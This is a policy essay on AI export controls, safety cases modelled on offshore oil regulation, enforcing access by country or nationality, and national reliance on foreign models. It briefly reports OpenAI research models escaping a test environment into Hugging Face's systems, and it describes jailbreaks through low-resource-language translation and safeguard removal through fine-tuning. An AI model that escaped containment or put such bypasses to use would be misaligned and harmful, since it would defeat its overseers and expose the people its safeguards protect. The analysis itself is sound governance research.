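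AI developers face less foreign competition than Netscape did. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, and a small team could write a good program, while the strongest AI models need enormous computing power. But Kimi K3 suggests that a control on American models may not keep an ability scarce for long.

Encryption reviewers also had a simpler task. Officials could judge most products from documents, because an encryption product's key length and method are strong indicators of its strength. Testers can't learn from a document how well a model breaks into networks. They have to experiment, and a different team might find an ability that the first one missed. An encryption company generally needed a new review only if it changed the encryption, whereas an AI developer may change its safeguards several times a month, and any of those changes might matter.

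A weak encryption key exposed the person who used it. If Heron refuses to write attack code for a customer in Lyon, the customer's data is no less secure, although a security team there may lose a useful tool. A second, more limited version of an AI model could therefore be easier to justify than Netscape's international browser was. Because the browser ran on the customer's computer, Netscape couldn't take it back or strengthen it from California. Reviewers therefore had to decide before the software left the country, as they would if a company released a model's weights, but not if it hosted the model itself.

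### Acting within hours

Supporters of the June order can accept most of these differences and still defend it. Officials thought they faced an urgent danger, and according to David Sacks, Anthropic had already refused a request to deal with it. The June executive order gave them no power to stop a release, and writing an ordinary regulation would have taken months. A letter from the commerce secretary was the only available tool that could take effect at once and carried criminal penalties.

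If officials were right about the danger, this is a strong argument for acting on 12 June. It is a weaker argument for keeping the controls for more than two weeks without publishing a standard, and it doesn't make a chatbot's answer an export. It mainly supports an emergency power written for the purpose, which could cover both domestic and foreign users and give the developer a prompt hearing, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would.

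Because the letter was an export control, it was aimed only at foreigners' access. Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. If it could have, a criminal in Ohio could have kept exploiting the same weakness in Fable. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreign users next time, a similar letter would block only them and leave any dangerous flaw available to everyone else.

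## Where the comparison with safety cases fails

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It is much closer to what AI testers study than an export licence is, because it deals with what could go wrong when people use a product, while a licence depends mainly on who will receive it. British regulators have relied on safety cases for decades, and AI developers have started to write them. But a model sold worldwide is used in more settings than any one case can describe, so even if a developer's home state accepted a good safety case, other governments might not be able to rely on it.

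### The offshore regime after Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms, one of them run by a different company, kept sending oil into a shared pipeline, and the oil fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

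The Scottish judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and in 1990 he made 106 recommendations. Until then, government inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. Cullen wanted each operator to show in writing that it had found and controlled the dangers of its platform. He also wanted to move responsibility for safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The government did both, and the first offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea of a safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

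The rules now in force are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator of a production platform normally sends its safety case to the regulator at least six months before starting work, and can't start until the regulator accepts it. In the case, the operator has to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess how likely and how serious each would be, and describe the measures against it. The operator must also allow for local conditions, including the weather and the seabed. An independent verifier examines the equipment that matters most for safety.

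The operator must review the case at least every five years. It normally has to tell the regulator about a material change three months ahead and wait for acceptance. Moving a production platform to a new location always counts as a material change. Other changes are harder to classify, so the trade body OEUK has published examples graded "Yes", "Likely", "Possible", "Unlikely" or "No". According to HSE's *Material change to a safety case*, the regulator may challenge an operator's judgement. It can also order a revision, and if it rejects the result it can suspend the case, which shuts the platform down.

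### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose Heron's developer writes a safety case for selling the model to hospitals in state A. Its main claim is that Heron, as sold there, won't give meaningful help to anyone attacking a hospital's network. The developer argues that a filter blocks requests for attack code and that staff close the account of anyone who keeps trying. As evidence, it offers a test in which the filter blocked 990 of 1,000 attack requests, and records of how quickly staff closed a set of test accounts.

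In a safety case, the argument matters as much as the evidence. If a filter blocks 99% of requests and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A claim that the filter offers strong protection therefore depends on staff noticing the attempts. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two.

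### How AI developers took up the idea

Two papers brought safety cases into the discussion of advanced AI in 2024. Clymer and colleagues published the first in March. The second, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, October 2024), advised governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. AISI made safety cases a research programme, and its researchers drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. By 2025 Anthropic's safety policy called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of developers' policies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) described an American approval scheme that would make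 developers produce a safety case for release before they began development.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases have moved away from the engineering practice they are based on. In their view, AI researchers mostly argue at launch that tests have found nothing wrong, whereas aircraft engineers argue from decisions made throughout the design and use tests as one part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a case only confirms what its writers already believed. In a fatal British example, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review later found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger.

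OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. To guard against safety that exists only on paper, the guidelines require someone outside the team to write a dissenting report looking for holes in the case, and they let each of the senior leaders who review it veto the training run, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The company must also have a plan for pausing training if a new problem undermines the case.

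In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model and its safeguards must pass before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and watching the model during research, then relies more on its trained behaviour, on filters and on investigating misuse after release. So OpenAI does not assume that a model it considers safe for its own staff is safe for customers. Moving a model from Californian offices to Kenyan hospitals could change its setting just as much, but OpenAI's three stages don't distinguish between countries.

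### A platform, a drilling rig and a hosted model

A production platform has one site, one operator and one regulator. The British rules apply in waters around Great Britain and don't extend to Northern Ireland. Heron's servers may be in Oregon, but its effects on people depend on where those people are and how they use it.

A mobile drilling rig is a fairer comparison, because it travels between countries. Its owner must have a safety case accepted in Britain before moving the rig in British waters to work there, whatever another country's regulator has decided about it. The owner can reuse much of the engineering analysis but must show that the rig suits British conditions. The 2015 regulations also require the case to identify the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform, which is manageable for a drilling rig, but nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose AI model.

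A rig also arrives at a definite time, which gives the regulator a chance to stop it, but a hosted model can start serving customers in fifty countries at once. EU law creates a similar moment with its rule on placing a model on the market. In a country without such a rule, the regulator may learn of a launch from the news.

Connected products are another difficulty. If work on one installation could materially affect the risk on another, the British rules require a notice at least 21 days beforehand, which the companies can prepare together. An AI developer, by contrast, may never learn what its customers build. Suppose a Toronto company trains Heron further on its own data and sells the result to clinics. Such training can undo a safeguard. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the protections of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on only ten harmful examples, for less than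 20 cents. They found that even ordinary training data could weaken those protections.

Foreign laws and services change the setting too. If Heron gives a suicidal user the number of an American crisis line, a tester in California may count the answer as safe, but the number is useless to someone in Nairobi.

### Who accepts the risk, and for whom

Suppose A's law forbids the developer from running Heron until A's regulator has accepted its safety case. A refusal would keep Heron from users in B and C as well, but acceptance would only remove A's objection. It wouldn't show that Heron is safe in a Nairobi clinic or create a duty to the clinic's patients.

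British safety law generally requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They may stop when a further measure would cost grossly more than the safety it adds is worth. The result depends on whose safety the regulator counts. For example, reviewers who read Swahili and French might cost Heron's developer $10 million a year and prevent $1 million of harm in A and $30 million in B and C. If A's regulator counts only the harm in A, it could reasonably accept the safety case without the reviewers, because they cost ten times what they save there, but if it counts the harm in all three countries, it should insist on them.

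The regulator has some reason to protect people abroad, because a criminal in C who gets past Heron's filter in Swahili could attack a hospital in A. It has much less reason to worry about bad medical advice in Swahili. The offshore regime has a similar problem, since oil from a British platform can drift to Norway. But many of the people a platform endangers work on it. The regulations provide for formal consultation between the regulator, the companies and workers' representatives, whereas nobody represents Heron's users in Nairobi.

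Cullen's other reform rested on his view that a department promoting oil production should not also judge whether platforms were safe. CAISI would face a similar conflict, because it belongs to a department that promotes American business. Even if CAISI became an honest and skilled judge of safety cases, a foreign government would have reason to doubt how much weight it gave to harm abroad.

For now, neither the United States nor Britain requires a regulator to accept a safety case before a model is released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject an internal safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* said that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. A foreign government that relies on a developer's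 safety case is therefore mostly relying on the developer's own acceptance of it.

### Evidence that stays with the developer

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect that many governments will want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety tests before they allow it to be deployed. A published summary can provide only some of that confidence. A summary of the Nimrod's safety case might have looked convincing, because the faults were in the detail.

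OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four private organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose assessors have access to the company's evidence in a secure environment on its premises. That is deeper scrutiny than most governments could carry out themselves. But a health ministry in Nairobi doesn't choose the assessors or their questions. It may have to wait for whatever the assessors can publish, and they may never have tested the products its hospitals buy.

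One set of documents can serve more than one authority. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single policy for California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and it defines "systemic" risks so that the term covers both laws. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, an Irish company in the group is responsible for the European duties and an American one for the Californian duties. Sharing a policy saves paperwork, and it would help a third country that adopted similar rules. However, the policy describes how OpenAI manages risk in general, so a regulator would still need the evidence about a particular model.

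### When an update reopens the case

The offshore timetable also depends on changes being rare. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026. With three months' notice, it would have had to submit its revised case by 22 June, four days before even the limited preview of GPT-5.6 opened. A regulator could accept shorter notice, as the British one may, but it would then have to judge a new model in weeks. Every country that wanted its own review would face the same deadline, often with only a handful of specialists.

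Changes to an existing model are harder to notice than a new model, because a developer can change a filter, add a web browser or give the model access to customers' files without changing its name. Blockport reports that OpenAI must update its framework if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. But OpenAI mostly decides for itself what is material, whereas HSE can overrule an oil company on that question.

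### Do results hold in other languages and versions?

The best-known evidence on languages comes from 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University machine-translated 520 harmful English requests and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try several languages with little training text, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded with 79% of the requests. Developers have had three years to fix this, so the figures don't describe current models. But a safety case built on English tests at the time could have looked excellent while being badly wrong about Zulu.

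The international network of AI institutes examined the problem more broadly in a ten-language exercise led by Singapore. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five areas, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to get around safeguards. Both people and an AI system graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so a developer that translates its prompts but keeps its automatic grader may get the wrong score. The exercise did not include ChatGPT or Claude, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in the products a hospital is likely to buy.

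Test results can also fail to carry over between versions of one model. In April 2025 Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and it came second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd. The ranking measures popularity, so it is only indirect evidence about safety, but it shows how much two products with almost the same name can differ.

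Testers often receive versions with weakened safeguards, which raises the same problem. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the models in the Hugging Face incident as operating "with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing", and 日本時事新聞 adds that the main one was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The incident is alarming evidence about how well OpenAI contained such models, but not about what was available to ChatGPT customers that month. In other cases, such as ENISA's test of Mythos 5, outsiders don't know which version the testers received.

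### Which parts of a safety case travel

Supporters of safety cases can accept all this and still argue that other countries should reuse parts of a case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that rest on a system's capabilities from claims that hold only under stated constraints. A claim that a model can't do something dangerous applies in every country, but a claim that depends on filters, staff or permitted uses holds only where those conditions are met.

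The first example is a claim about capability. Testers in A remove Heron's safeguards, give it good hacking tools and run it 50 times against a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. It never gets past step 6. This result should hold for users in Nairobi, because changing the language or bypassing a filter won't give Heron a skill it lacks. Testing without safeguards also helps, since the finished product will probably do no better. C's government could sensibly accept the result without repeating the test.

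Even so, it should read the claim narrowly. Fifty failures are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and a more skilled team might get more out of the model. The result also depends on the target. Heron completed six steps of the attack, and breaking into a Nairobi clinic that runs ten-year-old software may take only five. C's testers could check this by building a copy of a typical clinic network and repeating the attack on it.

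Now take the claim that Heron's filter and the staff who watch for repeated attempts together keep attackers out. The filter blocked 99% of requests in English. Suppose it blocks 90% in Swahili. An attacker then needs about 10 attempts, instead of 100, for a roughly two-in-three chance of success. Staff who reliably close an account after 30 suspicious requests would stop most attackers writing in English but very few writing in Swahili. If they can't read Swahili, they may not notice the requests at all. C would have to retest the filter in its own languages, on the product its hospitals use, and find out who monitors the accounts.

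This division of labour would save a small country a great deal of work, but Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case into separate cases for separate stages, because decisions in one part of a system's life affect the others. Splitting the case between countries could cause the same problem. C might accept A's capability result and test the Swahili filter itself, then miss a danger that arises only when a local product gives Heron new tools. C would need to see the whole argument to know which of A's assumptions no longer held.

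The part of the safety case that holds in every country is also shrinking. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" cyber threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could previously argue that its models lacked this ability, which would have been true wherever they were used, but for Astra it has to argue that its safeguards work.

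## Whether one model can be released on different terms in different countries

A developer that relies on safeguards can set them differently for different customers. It can put a stricter filter on Heron in state B than in state A without retraining the model, or sell Heron in A but not in B. Both are technically easy if the developer knows where its customers are, but it may struggle to find that out.

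Many disputes about testing across borders would shrink if developers could sort their users accurately. Suppose A's regulator wants Heron to refuse all questions about breaking into networks, while B's wants hospital technicians to get answers. The developer could give each government the version it asked for if it could sort users accurately, but otherwise it runs one version and the stricter demand applies everywhere. If only one government has acted so far, its order applies everywhere until someone withdraws it, as happened with the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The Brussels effect also depends on the difficulty of sorting users.

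Sorting users by country wouldn't address every concern. A government that fears foreign hackers cares about the version sold abroad, so it gains little from a rule that applies only at home.

### Where the user seems to be

Every request to a hosted model comes from a network address, and commercial databases match most addresses to a country. A developer can therefore block a country quickly and at almost no cost. But users can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN).

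At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it ran as usual elsewhere. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. Some of them may have gone back to working without ChatGPT, but the timing suggests that many regained access.

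Developers can respond by blocking VPN traffic. Jin (2026) reported in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* that Claude users in several places, including Russia, said they had lost their accounts for using VPNs, although Anthropic had announced no change of policy. Blocking VPNs also hurts legitimate customers, because many companies require travelling staff to use one for security.

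The country of the bank that issued a user's payment card is a second clue. Checking it takes little extra work, since the company has to take payment anyway, but it doesn't help with free accounts, and a friend or reseller abroad can pay for the user. A foreign card doesn't prove that the user is abroad either. According to *Claude封号简史* (袁 2026), a history of Claude account bans, the payment page now accepts the Chinese card network UnionPay and lists China as a billing country, though Anthropic still doesn't serve the mainland. A Chinese student in Toronto could use a UnionPay card and a Chinese billing address without breaking the company's rules.

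Cloud companies also sell settings that keep a customer's data in a chosen region. Ansari lists these among the controls that major providers already offer, and Anthropic's version lets customers choose between United States and worldwide processing. The setting determines where the servers are, so it can satisfy a privacy law, but it doesn't identify users or establish where they are. A server in Oregon can process a request from someone in Minsk.

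### Who owns the customer

A business customer can give its registration number to show the developer where it is legally registered, but a company in a blocked country can get around this check by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that companies from China and other restricted places had kept using Claude through such subsidiaries. Anthropic therefore added an ownership test, which excludes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

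Under this test, a Singapore software firm with only Singaporean staff loses access to Claude if a Shenzhen company owns 60% of it. If the Shenzhen company owns 40% through two holding companies, Anthropic has to trace the shares and then judge whether the Shenzhen company controls the firm by some other means. Anthropic also loses sales under the test, and TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

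The test did not end the evasion. Ten months later, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cited reports that the Chinese companies Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. When a cloud provider resells a model, the developer also depends on how carefully that provider checks its customers.

### Why Anthropic could not sort users by nationality

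The June letter forbade access by foreign nationals wherever they were, so even a perfect location check would not have been enough. Had Anthropic blocked every country except the United States, it would have cut off an American in Toronto who could lawfully use Fable, and left a Canadian in Seattle with access the letter forbade.

The developer would also find it hard to establish who needs a licence. Under the ordinary export rules, permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons, so the developer would have to see a Brazilian's immigration papers as well as their passport.

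Anthropic had begun checking some users' identities only in April. Its *Identity verification on Claude* explains that individuals may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. The check establishes that a real person matches the document. But Anthropic accepts driver's licences, which usually don't state citizenship, and a user who passes can still lend the account to someone else. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, the policy covered consumer accounts but not business or API customers. For those customers, Anthropic might know the company but not the individual user.

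The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. By Anthropic's count, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Even if each user could photograph a passport in five minutes, the company would have had to design the check, find staff for disputed cases and include every business customer's employees. It could perhaps have kept access open for a few customers, such as defence contractors, which already record their employees' citizenship to comply with arms-export rules. But it would have had to verify those records that evening, and a serious mistake could have brought criminal penalties.

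EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that Anthropic's own policy, in force since 12 November 2026, instead bases eligibility on where a user is and who owns the company. A Chinese passport doesn't by itself disqualify anyone, but some users lost access after showing one, while others kept it. Anthropic has published no totals, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers treat the passport as evidence of location.

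### One million users and a 1% error

An invented example shows why the wording of a ban matters. Suppose a service has one million users, and 200,000 of them are foreign nationals whom the government wants to exclude. If the developer's check misses only 1% of them, 2,000 prohibited users keep their access.

If the law tolerates no errors, the developer breaks it 2,000 times and can be sure of complying only by shutting the service down, which also cuts off the 800,000 citizens. If the law requires reasonable care, the developer can show the regulator how the check works, remove people it later finds were let through by mistake, and keep serving everyone else.

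A more accurate check doesn't make the strict rule workable. If the developer misses only one foreign national in a million, and 200,000 of them are on the service, there is still about an 18% chance that at least one gets through. A tighter check also usually rejects more citizens. If the developer wrongly turns away 2% of them, 16,000 people lose a service they are legally allowed to use.

American export law is closer to the strict version. The Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving that a company was careless, although it may reduce them if the company has a serious compliance programme. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down because it couldn't comply immediately with a ban based on nationality without turning everyone away. If the letter had given Anthropic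 60 days to introduce reasonable checks, most Americans could probably have kept Fable, but so could many of the foreigners whom officials wanted to exclude at once.

### Lists of approved customers

A developer can avoid sorting millions of unknown users by admitting only organisations it has examined. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Ten days before the export letter, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would get Mythos Preview, the version before Mythos 5, once each met the company's security requirements. Free Press Journal names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

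With about 200 customers, a developer can look into each one's ownership, security and reasons for wanting the model, and it can close an account if something goes wrong. A dishonest employee could still share access, or a hacker could steal a password, but the developer has few accounts to watch. A government can also change who is on an approved list. Commerce used such a list when it first relaxed the June order, so that access depended on each person's employer instead of their nationality. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that some of Anthropic's competitors have agreed to let the government approve or reject customers for their strongest models.

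The main drawback is that everyone not on the list goes without access. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing reached one in a thousand. The benefits extend somewhat beyond those with access, because many partners maintain software that other countries use. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and fixing a flaw in a widely used program also protects a hospital in Nairobi that uses the program but has no access to Mythos. But the hospital can't use Mythos to look for flaws in its own records system, which perhaps nobody else uses.

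### Different safeguards on the same model

Fable and Mythos show that one underlying model can support two products with different limits. A developer can also handle requests differently within one product. When Fable's filter blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so the customer usually still gets an answer. A company could use the same method to send security questions from one country to a weaker model while Fable answers that country's other questions.

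This would be much less restrictive than a national ban, but the developer would still have to decide which users get which version, using the checks already described. People who wanted the less restricted version would have a reason to evade those checks. Netscape had the same problem with its two browsers in the 1990s. Each additional version also needs its own tests. In the month before launching Fable, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Few companies could repeat that effort for twenty national versions.

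### Products held back from Europe

Companies have nevertheless released mass-market AI products at different times in different countries for years. Google offered its chatbot Bard in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had not received enough information about privacy. Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch, and blamed the EU's competition rules for the delay. These cases fit the wider pattern of European delays that the Centre for the Governance of AI found.

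Neither delay had much to do with testing for dangerous abilities, but both show that a regional release is commercially practical. They worked partly because the law did not require companies to keep out every user in the region. A European regulator would have little reason to punish Google if a few people in Munich used a VPN. Someone who disguises their location to get a product has also chosen to give up some of the protection the rule was meant to provide.

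### The ban on China

Users try harder to get around bans imposed for security reasons. Anthropic has never offered Claude in mainland China, yet Osawa writes in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Claude "quietly flourished in China" because businesses, including large technology firms, got around the restrictions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The company accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. Anthropic said the laboratories used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that it closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.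 Anthropic campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in stressing the threat, but it was also reporting a failure of its own ban.

Resellers make combining several imperfect checks less effective. If a location check and a card check each missed 10% of prohibited users, and their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. But a reseller with a foreign server, a valid card and a verified account holder can get customers past all the checks at once, so the errors aren't independent.

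According to 袁's account of Anthropic's share prospectus, customers later found in breach of the company's terms accounted for roughly 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. That covers every kind of breach, so the share from blocked countries is unknown. In the first half of the year, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts. It granted 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals it received, about 11%, so stricter enforcement also removed many legitimate users. The ban still had gaps in October, when IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported that resale was growing quickly.

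People who buy from resellers may not get the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They compared answers from 24 models sold by three of the services with the official models' characteristic patterns, and 11 didn't match. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The resellers' models also differed unpredictably from the official ones in their safety behaviour. A clinic that buys "Gemini" this way can't rely on Google's tests, or on any government's, because it may be using a different model.

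A ban that some users evade can still have an effect, depending on its purpose. If a government wants to keep an unsafe medical chatbot from the public, stopping 95% of users prevents most of the injuries. If it wants to keep a hacking tool from a foreign intelligence service, stopping 95% could fail completely, because the service has the money and skill to be among the other 5%. There is no good estimate of how many Chinese users Anthropic's ban has deterred. The ban has probably made large-scale use slower and more expensive, and cautious companies may have stayed away, but it has not kept Claude from well-funded laboratories.

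### Products built on the model

All these checks apply to the developer's own customers, who may be serving other people. In 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, which planned to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build products on it for banks, hospitals and public bodies. Anthropic can check Tata, but when a patient uses a hospital's Claude-based booking service, Anthropic may see only another request from Tata's account.

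The developer can require Tata by contract to exclude certain countries and to demand the same of the hospital. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises that after the June order both developers and their customers need to consider controls on users' nationality. But each further company in the chain can make mistakes or ignore the contract. A small firm may not know how to check a passport, and a hospital has good reasons not to ask patients for one before booking an appointment.

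If the developer can't trust these checks, it can cut off the whole product, but permitted patients then lose the booking service too. Dividing access among end users therefore works best for products whose operators already know who their users are, such as a bank's staff software, and worst for anonymous public services.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still attach legal conditions to their use. In September 2024 Meta released versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images, under terms that gave no licence to individuals or companies based in the EU. A company in Lyon would have had no legal right to build a product on these models, although they would still have run on its computers. The restriction did not apply to people who only used products containing the models, so a Canadian company could build such a product and offer it to Europeans.

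Copies and modified versions make the condition harder to enforce. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), and users increasingly published their own adaptations. A developer can ask the site to block downloads from one country, but someone elsewhere can download the file once and share it.

Fortune (2026) reported that when the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the June shutdown, it promoted the model as a form of intelligence that nobody could withdraw. But Z.ai also can't repair downloaded copies if a tester later finds a dangerous flaw. It could run a stricter version on its own servers for customers in one country, but those customers could still download the original.

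### What can be divided, and at what scale

Developers can fairly reliably enforce different access terms for a hosted model among a few hundred organisations, even across more than a dozen countries. They can also enforce different terms by country among hundreds of millions of people, provided the law accepts that some will get around the restrictions. They can't yet do this by nationality on that scale, and only contracts let them control who uses other companies' products built on the model. Once they publish the weights, they can no longer restrict access.

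A government can mostly confine a rule's effects to its own country by setting a condition on sales there and requiring reasonable care. An immediate ban based on nationality that allows no mistakes is likely to stop the service everywhere, including for the government's own citizens.

Better identity checks would reduce that spillover, but users abroad might not benefit. In June American companies lost access to Fable along with everyone else, which gave them a strong reason to press for its return. If Anthropic could identify foreigners accurately, the next order might not affect those companies, and foreign users would lose some of their most influential allies in Washington.

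## Whether countries that depend on foreign models can do without them

Foreign users need allies in Washington mainly because they have no equally good alternative to American models. If a Canadian hospital could replace an American model within an hour and notice little difference, an American order would barely affect the hospital, though the developer would lose a customer. The home state's influence abroad therefore depends on how good the substitutes are and who controls them.

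Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argued in August 2026 that countries that depend on foreign models can reduce the danger but not remove it. In their view, the United States has shown that it can cut off a leading model within days, and almost no other country can afford to build a rival. They recommend combining access guarantees between governments, domestic computing, open-weight models and capacity shared between states.

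### What independence would cost

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models. The cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend a single large run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for a leading developer, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs at least 130 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the main supercomputer in Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts.

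Better training methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a determined state can usually build something like last year's model. But many national projects still depend on other countries in some way. About 70% have a foreign partner, usually an American one, according to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The United Arab Emirates, one of the biggest spenders, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for chips.

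Other options are far cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run open-weight or licensed models for its government and essential services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost a few million more.

### What would have worked on 12 June

Suppose a hospital in Lyon had moved its records software to Fable 5 on the day of its release, then lost the model three days later under the American export order. Its easiest remedy would have been to return to one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed online, or switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The loss in June was therefore a fairly mild test of whether countries can do without foreign models. Some businesses had to stop mid-task, but few can have rebuilt their work around a product that was three days old. An order covering every American model would be much harder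 to cope with.

A guarantee in the hospital's contract would not have helped, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Consultation might have allowed more time. An exemption for French users could easily have failed, because Anthropic would have had as much trouble telling them from Russian users as it had telling Americans from foreigners. A workable exemption would have had to name organisations in advance, as the Commerce Department did two weeks later for American institutions.

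Servers in France would have helped only if the hospital or the French state controlled the model weights on them. Customers who used Fable through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time as everyone else, because Anthropic was the one that had to comply.

An open-weight model would have kept the service running even under a ban on all American models, if someone had already downloaded the weights, bought the chips and practised the switch. These preparations are expensive for a single hospital. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $1.9 million.

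A health ministry could afford that, and several small states could share the cost. But a shared centre would need spare capacity for emergencies, because all its members would lose their usual models on the same day. Europe's planned AI computing "gigafactories" were not available for this in June.

### Why Europe built Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make even allies build their own systems, because no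 assurance was fully credible.

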